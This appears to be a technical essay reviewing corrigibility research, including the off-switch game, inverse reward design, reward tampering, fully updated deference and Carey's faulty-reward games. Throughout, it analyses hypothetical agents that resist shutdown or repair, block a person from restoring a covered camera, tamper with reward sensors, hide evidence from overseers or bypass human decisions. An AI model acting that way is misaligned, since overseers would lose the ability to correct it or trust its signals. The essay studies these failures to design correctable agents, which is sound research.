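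Designers who raise an agent's uncertainty to make it defer more can also make it less useful. *The Off-Switch Game* simulates a robot that serves many customers and gets a noisy reading of what each one wants. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the readings justify. Uncertainty beyond that level makes it defer more and help less, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from.

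Bell curves and this particular pattern of error are convenient for the mathematics, but nothing guarantees that they fit. The worked example already breaks the first assumption, since U has only two possible values. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, remove both assumptions. They represent a fallible human as one who with some probability wants the opposite of what is good for her, and show that the robot's best move depends on five numbers:

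- the chance that the action is good
- its average benefit if it is good
- its average harm if it is bad
- the chance that the human chooses correctly if it is good
- the chance that she chooses correctly if it is bad

From these, deferring is better than acting at once exactly when

(chance bad) × (chance she stops it) × (average harm) > (chance good) × (chance she stops it) × (average benefit)

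The left side is the harm the human prevents, and the right side is the benefit she wrongly blocks. The robot should also check that waiting is better than switching itself off, which is true in all the cases below.

| The human's mistakes | Value of waiting | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a good action a quarter of the time, never allows a bad one | 6 | 2 |
| Blocks a good action half the time, never allows a bad one | 4 | 0 |
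| Allows a bad action half the time, never blocks a good one | 6 | 2 |
| Allows a bad action nine times in ten, never blocks a good one | 4.4 | 0.4 |

A single error rate does not distinguish a human who is too permissive from one who is too cautious. Only excessive caution gives the robot a reason to act without her. If she is too permissive, however careless she is, the robot loses nothing by deferring to her, because it would have acted anyway and she occasionally stops a mistake. This is a problem for safety because people who oversee a powerful system would probably want to err on the side of caution.

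### A robot that learns what the human prefers

In these versions of the game, the robot starts with beliefs about U, and the model leaves out how it formed them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add that step in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. The human first sends the robot a message containing her choices between pairs of options. In their example, she prefers a risotto recipe with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5, one with 7 to one with 5, and so on. The robot uses these choices to estimate how much she would like any amount of butter, with a margin of uncertainty. It can then make a new recipe, stay with the usual one, or let her decide.

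Four cases follow:

| | Human never errs | Human sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is certain | Deferring is never worse | Deferring is never best |
| Robot is uncertain | Deferring is always best | Depends on the amounts of error and uncertainty |

This matches the earlier results, though the uncertainty now comes from learning. When the human makes mistakes, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to defer.

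Benavoli and colleagues find it artificial that the human in the 2017 generalization sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for her. This is a fair criticism of the model's psychology, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, because with only two choices every mistake means picking the worse one. Their stronger criticism is that the robot in that model never learns anything about the human's preferences.

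They also put a penalty on messages. The certain robot in the top left cell gains nothing by asking, so even a tiny penalty makes it decide alone, even when the human never errs. The human does best to report her preferences honestly, at least when her only limitation is that she cannot tell very similar options apart. The robot is trying to give her what she wants, and a false message would misdirect it.

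In 1,000 simulated games, the human sent 30 noisy comparisons and the robot estimated her preferences by one of four methods. Robots using the three methods that tracked uncertainty deferred in some games and decided alone in others. Robots using the fourth, which produced a single best estimate as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. This result is a check on the mathematics more than separate evidence, since a robot with no measure of its own uncertainty cannot see any value in asking. Benavoli and colleagues count a robot that does not defer as one that disables its off switch. This is too harsh when the robot decides to do nothing, because the human then still controls what happens next.

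Developers of language models commonly show people two answers and ask which is better. In a later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon point out that people sometimes can't compare the two. Someone who must pick anyway may pick at random and reverse the choice next time, which looks to the robot like irrationality. The robot has less reason to defer to people who seem less reliable, so letting them answer "I can't compare these" should help keep it under their supervision.

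### Reward signals as evidence

The off-switch game contains no reward signal, but Russell extends the idea to reward in *Human Compatible*. His example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo receives +1 for a win and cannot tamper with that reward, because it can only place stones on a board, and no arrangement of stones changes the scoring code. Russell then imagines a much more capable version that works out that it is running on a computer. It places stones in patterns to communicate with whoever is watching, and eventually persuades them to reprogram its reward signal so that it always receives +1.

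Russell argues that it is a mistake to treat the reward signal and the actual reward as the same thing. In his alternative, the signal "reports on (rather than constitutes) reward accumulation". The agent tries to accumulate actual reward, which it never observes directly, and the signal is only evidence of how well it is doing. A person who presses a button marked 7 gives the agent information about their preferences, which may be noisy, rather than 7 units of reward. Russell's slides for a 2017 conference talk give the consequence as "Hijacking the mechanism loses information" (Future of Life Institute, 2017).

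In the worked example, suppose the agent can try its action on a small scale and read the camera before deciding whether to go ahead in full. If the camera has a clear view of the box, the agent learns whether the action is good, goes ahead only if it is, and expects 8. If a sheet of paper with a 1 on it covers the lens, the camera reads 1 either way. The agent knows that it wrote the 1 itself, so it learns nothing, has to rely on its original beliefs, and expects 4. The paper lowers the agent's expected value by 4, and the agent gains nothing in return because it does not value a 1 on the camera.

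An agent could also tamper with the person who sends the signal. It might change the person's tastes so that they are easier to please and sincerely report large rewards. Russell replies that the agent gains nothing from this if its objective is what the person originally wanted. The designers have to build in that condition, because an agent whose objective was whatever the person wants at the time would have a reason to change their tastes.

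Russell's answer to wireheading is an informal argument without its own theorem. It relies on the value of information, and it works only if the agent has a roughly correct idea of how the reward signal relates to what the signal measures.

### The stated reward as evidence

People also give an agent evidence when they write its reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the function that designers write down as an observation of the one they meant. To interpret it, the agent considers the situations the designers had in mind. Their assumption is that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in those situations:

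P(stated reward, given the intended one) ∝ exp(β × average intended reward that the stated one produces in training)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β means a more competent designer. The agent uses the stated function to infer a probability for each function the designers might have intended.

The test environment is a grid called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and writes a reward function for training maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot then has to cross maps on which 5 per cent of the squares are lava, which the designer forgot to include in the reward function. A robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through the lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design reasons that a function with a large penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the training maps,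 so it can't infer from the stated function whether lava is safe.

Knowing this is not enough, because a robot that maximizes average reward would go back to using the mean of the possible reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of those functions. It then usually avoids the lava, even when it has no lava detector and sees only unfamiliar sensor readings. It does less well when a classifier first sorts every square into one of the known types, because the classifier can mistake lava for a target.

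Another version is closer to reward tampering. Two sensors give matching readings for every square in training, but on the new maps one sensor reads some squares as a target and the other reads them as grass. The literal robot can go to those squares. The inverse reward design robot does not know which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so it goes to a square that both sensors read as a target.

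The box and the camera also agree throughout training. Designers who write "maximize the number the camera reads" might have meant the number on the camera or the number on the box. Suppose the agent considers these equally likely and has time either to put up the paper or to improve the world, which raises the box from 0.6 to 0.8. Putting up the paper scores 1 if the designers meant the camera and 0.6 if they meant the box. Improving the world scores 0.8 in either case. Both actions average 0.8, but improving the world has the better worst case.

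This does not rule out tampering in general. With time for both tampering and improvement, the agent would score 1 on one reading and 0.8 on the other, at least as good as improvement alone on either reading. It would then have reason to leave the lens clear only if the paper would hide useful information, or if it asked people which reading they meant and their answer favored a clear lens. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be key, partly because worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. They also note that their reward functions are simple weighted sums and that the method fails if no candidate is close to the intended function. Nobody in Lavaland tries to correct the robot, so the experiment supports this way of reading a reward function but does not test whether the robot would accept restoration.

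### Why such an agent would welcome restoration

Suppose the paper is already over the lens, perhaps because an earlier version of the agent put it there or a draught blew it there. Removing it raises the assistance agent's expected value from 4 to 8, so the agent has reason to let people remove it, to remove it itself if they are busy, and to tell them if it cannot reach. The agent therefore meets the requirement to repair or report broken safety measures without a separate rule, as long as the information is worth the effort.

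The person's attempt to remove the paper is also evidence of what they want, because they probably prefer the camera without it. This evidence matters most when the agent changed the signal because it believed it was fixing a mistake. The agent can guard the change, undo it, or let people decide, which are the same three options it has in the off-switch game. People who know what they intended will keep a good change and undo a bad one, so the agent has the same reason to let them decide as it does in that game. As before, that reason weakens as people become more likely to make errors.

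This agent should accept restoration more easily than shutdown. Switching it off prevents a harmful action but also loses whatever help it could have given later, whereas restoring its signal lets it keep working and see more clearly whether it is doing good. The benefit lasts only while the signal can still change what the agent does. An agent that has already made up its mind about what people want would expect the same number, whether 8, 4 or any other, with the paper up or down, so it would gain nothing from a clear view of the box.

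## The same restoration decision faced by both agents

A sheet of paper with a 1 on it covers the camera lens, and the box behind the sheet shows 0.6. A person has noticed the sheet and is reaching for it. If nothing stops her, she will look at it and then either take it down or leave it up. The agent can block her, take the sheet down itself, or let her decide.

These options match the three moves of the off-switch game. Blocking is acting at once, taking the paper down is switching off, and letting her decide is waiting. This restoration game is only an illustration that combines the model in *The Off-Switch Game* with Cohen and Hutter's box and camera. Neither source contains it.

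A reward-seizing agent values the number the camera reads. With the earlier figures, it gets 100 if the paper stays up and 60 if it comes down. If she takes the paper down with probability q, the agent's expected value from letting her decide is 100 − 40q.

An assistance agent values leaving the sheet of paper up by how much better or worse that is for the human than taking it down. The agent does not know why the sheet is there. With probability 0.8, it is a calibration card that a technician needs, and leaving it up is worth +10 to the human. With probability 0.2, it is a leftover that misleads everyone who relies on the camera, and leaving it up is worth −20. The human can tell which it is by looking.

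| | Block her | Take the paper down | Let her decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seizing agent | 100 | 60 | 100 − 40q |
| Assistance agent | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The rows are in different units, so only the order within each row matters. The reward-seizing agent does better by blocking her than by letting her decide, except when q is 0, where the two options tie because there is nothing to block. The assistance agent does best by letting her decide.

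If she takes the sheet down only when it is a leftover, q is 0.2, and letting her decide is worth 92 to the reward-seizing agent. That agent would give up to 8 to keep her away from the camera. The assistance agent would give up to 4 to make sure she can decide, for instance by unlocking the door to the camera room.

A reward-seizing agent will also stand aside if blocking her would lose it more than 8, so an agent that lets someone take the paper down could be of either kind. Unlocking the door is better evidence, although a reward-seizing agent might do even that if it expected a show of cooperation to bring it more reward later.

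### A human choice modelled as chance

An informal argument early in *The Off-Switch Game* explains the difference. Suppose the robot treats the human as an ordinary part of its surroundings. Her decision is then a random draw with fixed odds, unrelated to how good the action is. If she allows the action with probability p, waiting is worth

p × U + (1 − p) × 0

The value of waiting is an average of what the robot would get by acting and what it would get by switching off. An average of two numbers cannot exceed the larger one, so the robot never prefers to wait and is at best indifferent, for example when U is 0. The paper compares this to the result of Soares and colleagues, whose agent could at best be indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

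The same thing happens to the assistance agent if a weighted coin replaces the person. Suppose the coin leaves the paper up 80 per cent of the time, as often as she would. The agent's average value for leaving it up is 4, so letting the coin decide is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Blocking is still worth 4, so the agent now blocks.

| | Block | Let a person who can tell decide | Let a coin with the same odds decide |
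|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seizing agent | 100 | 92 | 92 |
| Assistance agent | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |

The assistance agent is just as unsure in both cases, and the paper comes down just as often. The person adds 4.8 because she takes it down in the right cases. In general,

value of letting her decide = (chance she leaves the paper up × average value of leaving it up) + covariance

Here the covariance measures how closely her choice follows the value of leaving the paper up. It is zero for the coin and 4.8 for the person, and the 4.8 more than offsets the 0.8 that the agent loses by averaging 4 with 0.

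For the reward-seizing agent, the covariance is zero whoever decides, because the camera reads 1 whether the sheet is a calibration card or a leftover. That difference guides her choice but doesn't affect the agent's payoff. This is true even if the agent knows exactly why she takes some sheets down and leaves others, and can predict her perfectly. Its predictions only help it decide when blocking is worth the trouble, just as they would for a draught or falling object that might dislodge the paper.

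### Uncertainty about the signal and about what it stands for

Initial uncertainty doesn't explain why the assistance agent defers and the reward-seizing agent resists, because both start out uncertain. Before it runs its test, the reward-seizing agent that Cohen and colleagues describe doesn't know whether reward follows the box or the camera.

Suppose such an agent finds the paper already up and has not yet received a reward with it in place. It gives the camera hypothesis a probability c. If the camera hypothesis is right, keeping the paper is worth 100 and losing it leaves 60. If the box hypothesis is right, the agent gets 60 either way, provided the box stays at 0.6. The three options are then worth

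- 60 + 40c for blocking her
- 60 for taking the paper down
- 60 + 40c(1 − q) for letting her decide

With c at 0.5 and q at 0.2, these come to 80, 60 and 76. The doubt halves what the agent gains by blocking, from 8 to 4, but blocking is still best, and remains so at any c above zero as long as there is some chance she would take the paper down. An agent that strongly favoured the box hypothesis might prefer the paper gone if a clear view of the box would help it raise the number, but it could take the paper down without consulting anyone.

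This agent does not know what produces its reward. Its next reward will resolve that uncertainty, and it accepts that reward as conclusive. The assistance agent, by contrast, is uncertain about what the signal stands for. A reading of 1 from a camera with a paper over its lens cannot show whether people want the paper there, but the person reaching for the paper may know.

#### An agent that takes its evidence at face value

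An agent that has a goal other than reward, but is unsure what that goal is, can still end up acting like a reward maximizer. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies an agent that tries to maximize the true value of the state of the world. The agent doesn't know the true value function, so it uses reward to learn about it. A judge looks at the state and gives a reward equal to its true value, but the agent sees only the reward its sensor passes on, and it can change the sensor.

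Their simplest version of this agent updates its beliefs as if the sensor were always accurate. When it receives a reward of 1, it keeps only the value functions that assign the current state a value of 1. The value it believes it has achieved therefore always equals the reward it received. Everitt and Hutter prove that, as a result, it assigns every action the same expected value as a plain reward maximizer does, so its uncertainty does not stop it from tampering.

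In the chess example, the agent can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It believes losing is worth −1 with probability 2/3 and +1 with probability 1/3. That makes losing worth −1/3 on average, so the agent should choose the neutral position. Instead it loses on purpose and sets its sensor to read 1. A reward of 1 for a lost game is impossible if losing is worth −1, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good and counts its result as 1.

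Suppose a person tries to reset the sensor, which does not happen in the original example. With an accurate sensor, the agent would expect −1/3 from the lost game. With the tampered sensor it expects 1, so it has a reason to block her, even though it is trying to find out what the judge really values.

Everitt and Hutter remove the incentive by allowing the agent only those actions whose predicted rewards match its current beliefs about value. The agent believes a lost game has only a 1/3 chance of being worth 1, but fixing the sensor at 1 would make a reward of 1 certain, so the restriction rules this out. The agent can still learn from rewards that surprise it. In their analogy, seeing milk in the fridge is good evidence of milk, but the decision to look is not, and neither is a picture of milk held in front of one's eyes.

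They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, one for each combination of five world conditions and four sensor settings. The sensor could be honest, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at +3. The plain reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at +3. The restricted agent chose only from permitted actions, which in most configurations of the simulation were limited to states with an honest sensor.

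Everitt and Hutter warn that agents that learn from human behaviour instead of reward face the same incentive to tamper, which matters for the restoration game. Suppose an assistance agent assumes that the person approves of any sheet of paper she leaves up. If she sees the paper, the agent expects a value of 8. If the agent hides the paper from her, she is certain to leave it up, and the agent concludes that leaving it up is worth 10. It therefore hides the paper. An agent that reasons correctly knows that she cannot approve of a paper she has not seen, so it values hiding the paper at only 4 and lets her see it.

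#### An agent that has nothing else to go on

An agent can also value something beyond the signal without knowing when the signal is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that gets the maximum reward reading when it stands in the shower, because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot wants the true reward and may suspect that the shower reading is false, but from its point of view the reward for baking cakes could be the false one.

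They prove that if any kind of corruption is possible, no strategy does much better than any other in the worst case. Every strategy's worst-case regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the truth, is at least half that of the worst strategy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Wherever the true reward is 0.9 in one world, it is 0.1 in the other, and the corruption differs so that the robot sees the same readings in both. The robot therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two always add up to 1 per step.

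The theorem assumes that the robot has no information except the readings. A person who pulls it out of the shower could supply the missing information, provided the robot has reason to think she knows which reward is real. The person reaching for the paper does the same for the assistance agent.

The agent must also be willing to change its mind. *Stable Pointers to Value II* distinguishes agents that try to predict and maximize the reward they will receive from agents that judge future plans by their current utility function, or current standard of what is good. The second design removes the incentive to manipulate what the standard will be later. But in the restoration game, such an agent might already value leaving the paper up at +4. If it expects her to take the paper down a fifth of the time and will not revise the 4 when she does, it values letting her decide at only 3.2, so it blocks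 her. Although it has no interest in the camera's number, it treats her decision like the coin flip, as no evidence about whether the paper should stay up.

So the assistance agent defers only if, besides being in doubt, it has a goal beyond the signal and treats what the human does as evidence about that goal. Clark similarly argues that uncertainty about an objective has to be part of a capable agent's design. Such an agent may understand perfectly well that people gave it its objective and what they had in mind, but this affects its decisions only if its objective is defined as whatever they intended.

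### When a reward-seizing agent would let the human decide

A reward-seizing agent can have a reason to defer if its signal is below the maximum. Suppose its paper reads 0.8, so keeping the paper is worth 80. The agent cannot see the number on the box, but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is 1, making the restored signal worth 100, and a 70 per cent chance that it is 0.6, making the restored signal worth 60.

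Blocking is worth 80, and taking the paper down is worth 72 on average. What letting her decide is worth depends on when she takes the paper down:

| She takes the paper down | Value of letting her decide |
|---|---|
| Only when the box shows more than the paper | 86 |
| Always | 72 |
| Only when the box shows less than the paper | 66 |

In the top row, the agent prefers to let her decide, for the same reason as the assistance agent. She now chooses whatever gives the agent the most reward, so the theorem about deferring to a rational human applies here too, with "rational" meaning that she chooses this way.

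People who restore a signal are unlikely to behave like that. They take the paper down because it is false, and a false reading does more harm when the box shows a low number. Their behaviour is therefore probably closer to the lower two rows, where the agent does better by blocking them. The agent could also lift a corner of the paper and read the 86 without her help, so the exception matters mainly when people know something that the agent cannot easily find out.

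If the paper already reads 1, the exception disappears, because no correction can raise the signal.

### Where the willingness to defer comes from

In all these cases, an agent has a reason to leave the decision to a human when her choice follows the agent's own objective closely enough. This kind of corrigibility therefore depends on how a particular person's choices relate to the agent's objective. The same assistance agent defers to someone who can recognize a calibration card and blocks someone whose choices look random to it.

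The two agents differ in how reliably the human's choice serves their objectives. The assistance agent's payoff is the human's payoff by design, so her choice serves it whenever she chooses well. Her choice serves the reward-seizing agent only when what she wants happens to raise the camera's number, and in restoration what she wants usually lowers it.

None of this shows that anyone can build an assistance agent, because the restoration game simply gives the agent the right objective and correct beliefs about the odds and the person. Researchers study how such an agent might learn in a broader model called an assistance game. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines it as a game in which one human and one AI assistant share a reward function that only the human knows, so the assistant has to learn it. The best way to play then involves the human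 teaching and the assistant learning, even though nobody adds these as separate goals. But earlier analysis of these games assumed that both players could see the full state of the world, which is not true of an agent with a paper over its lens.

Solving these games is also difficult in practice, because the agent has to plan over many possible goals and needs an accurate model of how people behave. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents what it describes as the first scalable method; earlier work was limited to simple settings. The method extends AlphaZero, a program that learns to play board games by planning ahead, with a neural network that predicts the human's actions and the rewards. In a Minecraft building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, it outperformed agents that learn without planning ahead. This is progress on the planning problem, but the designers of a game can specify the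 set of possible goals in advance, which is much harder to do for everything a person might want.

Clark argues that the usual ways of training current AI systems don't produce this architecture, because they optimize behaviour against a fixed measure of reward and leave the system with no uncertainty about its objective. But Clark adds that people do catch the system's mistakes in training from human feedback. A system trained this way might come to expect oversight to correct its errors, and value it for that reason, even if it has no doubt about its goal.

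## Whether uncertainty about the objective keeps an agent correctable

An assistance agent lets a person decide because it expects to learn something from her choice. As the agent learns what she wants, it has less left to learn from her choices, but she makes mistakes as often as before. The agent may therefore reach a point where it expects to do better by deciding without her.

The off-switch example shows where that point lies. The action is worth +10 to the human if it is good and −20 if it is bad. Suppose she makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time in either case.

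| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for the human | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 6.8 | Wait |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 8.78 | Act |

In the second row, waiting is worth 0.98 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.78. Wrongly blocking good actions would now lose more value than stopping the few bad ones would save. Acting and waiting are worth the same when the agent's confidence is about 0.947. If she never made mistakes, waiting would be worth 9.8 in the second row and the agent would still wait, as the theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* implies.

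An agent can pass that point quickly. Suppose its confidence starts at 0.8 and she approves the action once. Because she is right nine times out of ten, its confidence rises to about 0.973, and it does better not to ask the next time the action comes up. If its confidence is 0.98 and she reaches for the off switch, the agent calculates an 84 per cent chance that she is mistaken, so going ahead is still worth about 5.3, compared with 0 for stopping.

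### An agent that expects to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have a stronger objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. The web page *updated deference* argues that even when people know something about an uncertain agent's objective that it does not, the agent has a better option than accepting shutdown. It can stay on, learn what they know, and then pursue the objective itself. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything.

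Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, gives the example of an agent that is unsure whether humans want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The agent then rules out blue paperclips and considers the other two options equally likely.

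Suppose the agent scores 1 if it makes only the right thing and 0 if it makes only the wrong one. Guessing then has an expected score of 0.5, as does making half of each. If the agent lets itself be switched off, people will go on to pursue what they want, which the agent might rate at 0.7, so shutdown is better than either. But if the agent can stay on, ask which theory is right and then act on the answer, it expects to score 1, so it prefers to keep the programmer away from the switch.

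The agent still has more reason to accept restoration than shutdown here, since it needs a working camera if it plans to stay on and learn. But that need gives it no reason to accept a change to the rule it uses to infer from evidence what people want. According to *updated deference*, an agent would by default resist such a change, just as an agent with a fixed goal resists a new goal.

The page considers several ways out and finds a problem with each:

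- Designers could make the agent believe that it cannot find out what people want. But it defers to people only if it thinks their behaviour follows what they want, and in that case it can learn from their behaviour.
- They could make it believe that people's behaviour fits every remaining theory. What people do would then have to be fairly good on all those theories, and a capable agent could probably find something better on all of them.
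- They could give it a doubt that no observation can resolve. The agent would then average over the possibilities and behave as if its goal were fixed.

The missing piece seems to be an agent that expects its final conclusion to be wrong, even after taking that expectation into account. The page compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which Death, who predicts people's choices very well, tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. Some decision theories can represent this situation, but nobody has turned it into a design for a correctable agent.

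### Whether a good learner still needs correcting

One reply is that an agent that has learned correctly needs less correction. If the confidence of 0.98 in the table is justified, the human does better on average when the agent acts. Russell argues similarly in his exchange with Yudkowsky, which Astral Codex Ten published. He thinks that even if the agent could never learn exactly what people want, getting close enough to give them 99.9 per cent of the value would probably still be far better than anything they could achieve without its help.

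Russell also objects that staying on to observe is itself an action. It might use up scarce resources or block the train tracks, so the agent should propose it and let people decide, as it would with any other action. This works if people judge such proposals well, but if they make mistakes, a confident enough agent has the same reason to act without asking as it had in the table.

Yudkowsky grants that an agent with a perfect rule for learning human values would be good to build. But he argues that it would still not be correctable, and that if the rule were slightly wrong, the agent would not let anyone fix it. Russell replies that an agent could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had given every better theory a probability of zero. In Yudkowsky's view, the agent stops asking, even if it is still uncertain, once it expects more evidence to be worth less than the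 effort of gathering it. He expects any learning rule that people can now write down to leave the agent far from human values at that point.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree about whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. This seems right. If an agent cannot end up with such a model, it stops deferring only as it becomes trustworthy, so the loss of deference does little harm. Otherwise, it can stop deferring while its model is still wrong, which is when people most need it to defer.

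In the worked example, making the agent wait at a confidence of 0.98 loses 0.62 if that confidence is justified, whereas letting it act loses 2.8 if the confidence should have been 0.8. People who see more than about an 18 per cent chance that the agent is overconfident in this way should want it to wait. They cannot rely on the agent to allow for this possibility, because its 0.98 already accounts for all of its own uncertainty.

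### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measures what people lose when a robot always obeys them. In its model, a human orders the robot to take an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow the order. The robot tries to do what is good for the human, and it treats her orders, which are sometimes mistaken, as evidence of what is good for her.

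A robot that has a correct model and does what seems best on all the evidence so far provably never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the human never makes mistakes. If the human does make mistakes, the robot that always obeys does worse, because its actions can be no better than the human's decisions.

In their simulations, a robot chooses among 10 actions, each described by 10 features that the human may care about. As the robot learns her preferences, it follows fewer of her orders, until it follows only those that are best for her. A human who makes more mistakes eventually gains more from the robot's independence, but the gain takes longer because her orders are also poorer evidence of her preferences.

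This supports Russell's reply as long as the robot's model is right. When Milli and colleagues remove some of the relevant features from the robot's model, it disobeys more than it should and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. Suppose a person chooses hotels partly by how quiet they are and the robot has no concept of noise. Her choices will look like mistakes, and the robot will overrule them. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeys somewhat more than it needs to but still outperforms one that always obeys. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

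Milli and colleagues also propose a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. One simple kind of learner should almost always agree with the first order it gets, because it has seen no evidence against it. So the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary learner when features were missing and just as well when none were.

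They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

### An agent with a faulty reward function

Missing features are only one way for a model to be wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, looks at agents with an error in the reward function itself. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original version of the assistance game.)

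In Carey's first game, an agent chooses between a safe path and a risky one. The safe path is worth 1 to the human. The risky path is worth

2 − 52θ

where θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The risky path is therefore worth either 2 or −50. She tells the agent which path to take, but it makes the choice.

In 90 per cent of cases, the agent has this formula right and is uncertain only about θ. In the other 10 per cent, a programmer has made a sign error and the agent uses 2 + 52θ, so it believes the risky path is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so although the agent is still uncertain about θ, it takes the risky path whatever she says and whatever it concludes about θ.

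The sign error and a θ of 1 occur together in 5 per cent of cases. A loss of 50 in those cases lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other 95 per cent can add at most 1.9, since no outcome is worth more than 2. The game therefore has an expected value of at most −0.6, whatever policy the human follows.

Adding an off switch to the risky path does not help if the agent can choose to ignore it, because the faulty agent expects more from carrying on. Carey then hard-codes the agent to stop whenever it is told to shut down. The human can now order the safe path first and shutdown second. A working agent takes the safe path and earns 1. A faulty agent starts down the risky path, is told to shut down, and stops with 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

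However, the hard-coded rule does not forbid the agent from avoiding the place where people can switch it off. In the next game, the faulty agent takes a route that does this, and the expected value falls below zero again. Carey also tries rewarding the agent for shutting down, which has its own problems.

The game is relevant to restoration because people would want to correct the faulty formula itself. Suppose the agent has learned that θ is 1. By its own formula, the risky path is worth 54 and the safe path it would take after a repair is worth 1, so it expects to lose 53 if people fix the sign. Although its designers meant it to serve the human, it has as clear a reason to block this repair as a reward-seizing agent has to guard its paper.

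Carey argues that other errors, such as mistaken starting beliefs, cause the same trouble as the sign error, so making the agent doubt its formula as well as θ would not be enough. To be safe, the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over so many possibilities is not practical. People also want an off switch for cases in which their other precautions have failed. Carey would therefore rather rely on one small, checked piece of code being right than on all the agent's beliefs being right.

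This advice is harder to follow for restoration than for shutdown. In a simple machine, a few lines of code can recognize a button press. But to recognize a restoration, an agent must know which arrangement the designers intended, and a faulty agent may be wrong about that.

### Signals that mislead and facts that people lack

Even a correctly programmed agent may not defer. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the result about deferring to a rational human depends on strong assumptions about both the agent and the information it receives.

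For uncertainty about the objective to keep an agent correctable, the agent has to value free information, for example. An agent that maximizes expected value is guaranteed to value it only if it is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, and a sophisticated agent would probably realize that its updating might go wrong. Neth shows that such doubts can make it rational to turn down free information.

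Designers may also want an agent that is more cautious than an expected-value maximizer, but some cautious agents avoid information because it might mislead them. An extreme case is an agent that considers only the worst outcome. In the off-switch example, this agent switches itself off without asking, because switching off guarantees 0 and waiting for a human who sometimes makes mistakes could end in −20. That is harmless here, but it would be dangerous if the agent ran an electricity network and switching off caused a blackout.

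Neth's other argument concerns misleading signals. In a version of the hotel example, the booking's value to the user, Alice, is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so her assistant Rob is 90 per cent sure that she wants it. Booking at once is worth 40. If Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, asking is worth 40.5. But Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, deferring to it is worth

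40.5 − 41ε

which falls below 40 once ε is more than about 1.2 per cent.

At an error rate of 2 per cent, deferring is worth about 39.7. Listening to Alice and then deciding is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Rob would book whatever she said. Neth argues that an agent can value information without deferring. In the off-switch game, deferring means giving up the decision, so an agent that only wants information would prefer to hear the answer and then decide for itself.

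Neth accepts that Rob is right to book, given what he believes, if Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable. But designers turned to uncertain agents because they could not write down the correct reward function, and now they have to get the agent's starting beliefs right instead, which may be no easier. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Russell argues that it is easier, because a method for working out human values should be much easier to write than the values themselves, just as a program for finding square roots is easier to write than the square root of a number with a trillion digits. This is plausible, but it only addresses how much work the designers save, not whether the agent will defer when they have made a mistake.

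To show why an agent might bypass a perfectly rational human who lacks some of its information, Garber and colleagues use a game about deleting files. A human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has some code for deleting the files, which is either legacy code or modern code, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values:

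| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the average is −1, so she stops it. On version 2.0 the average is 2, so she lets it run. The game is then worth 1 on average.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average. When the assistant waits, she can infer that the code is modern, so she lets it run on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0, for an average of 2.5. The game is then worth 1.75 on average. The best plan for both of them has the assistant bypass her half the time, even though she never makes a mistake and they want the same thing.

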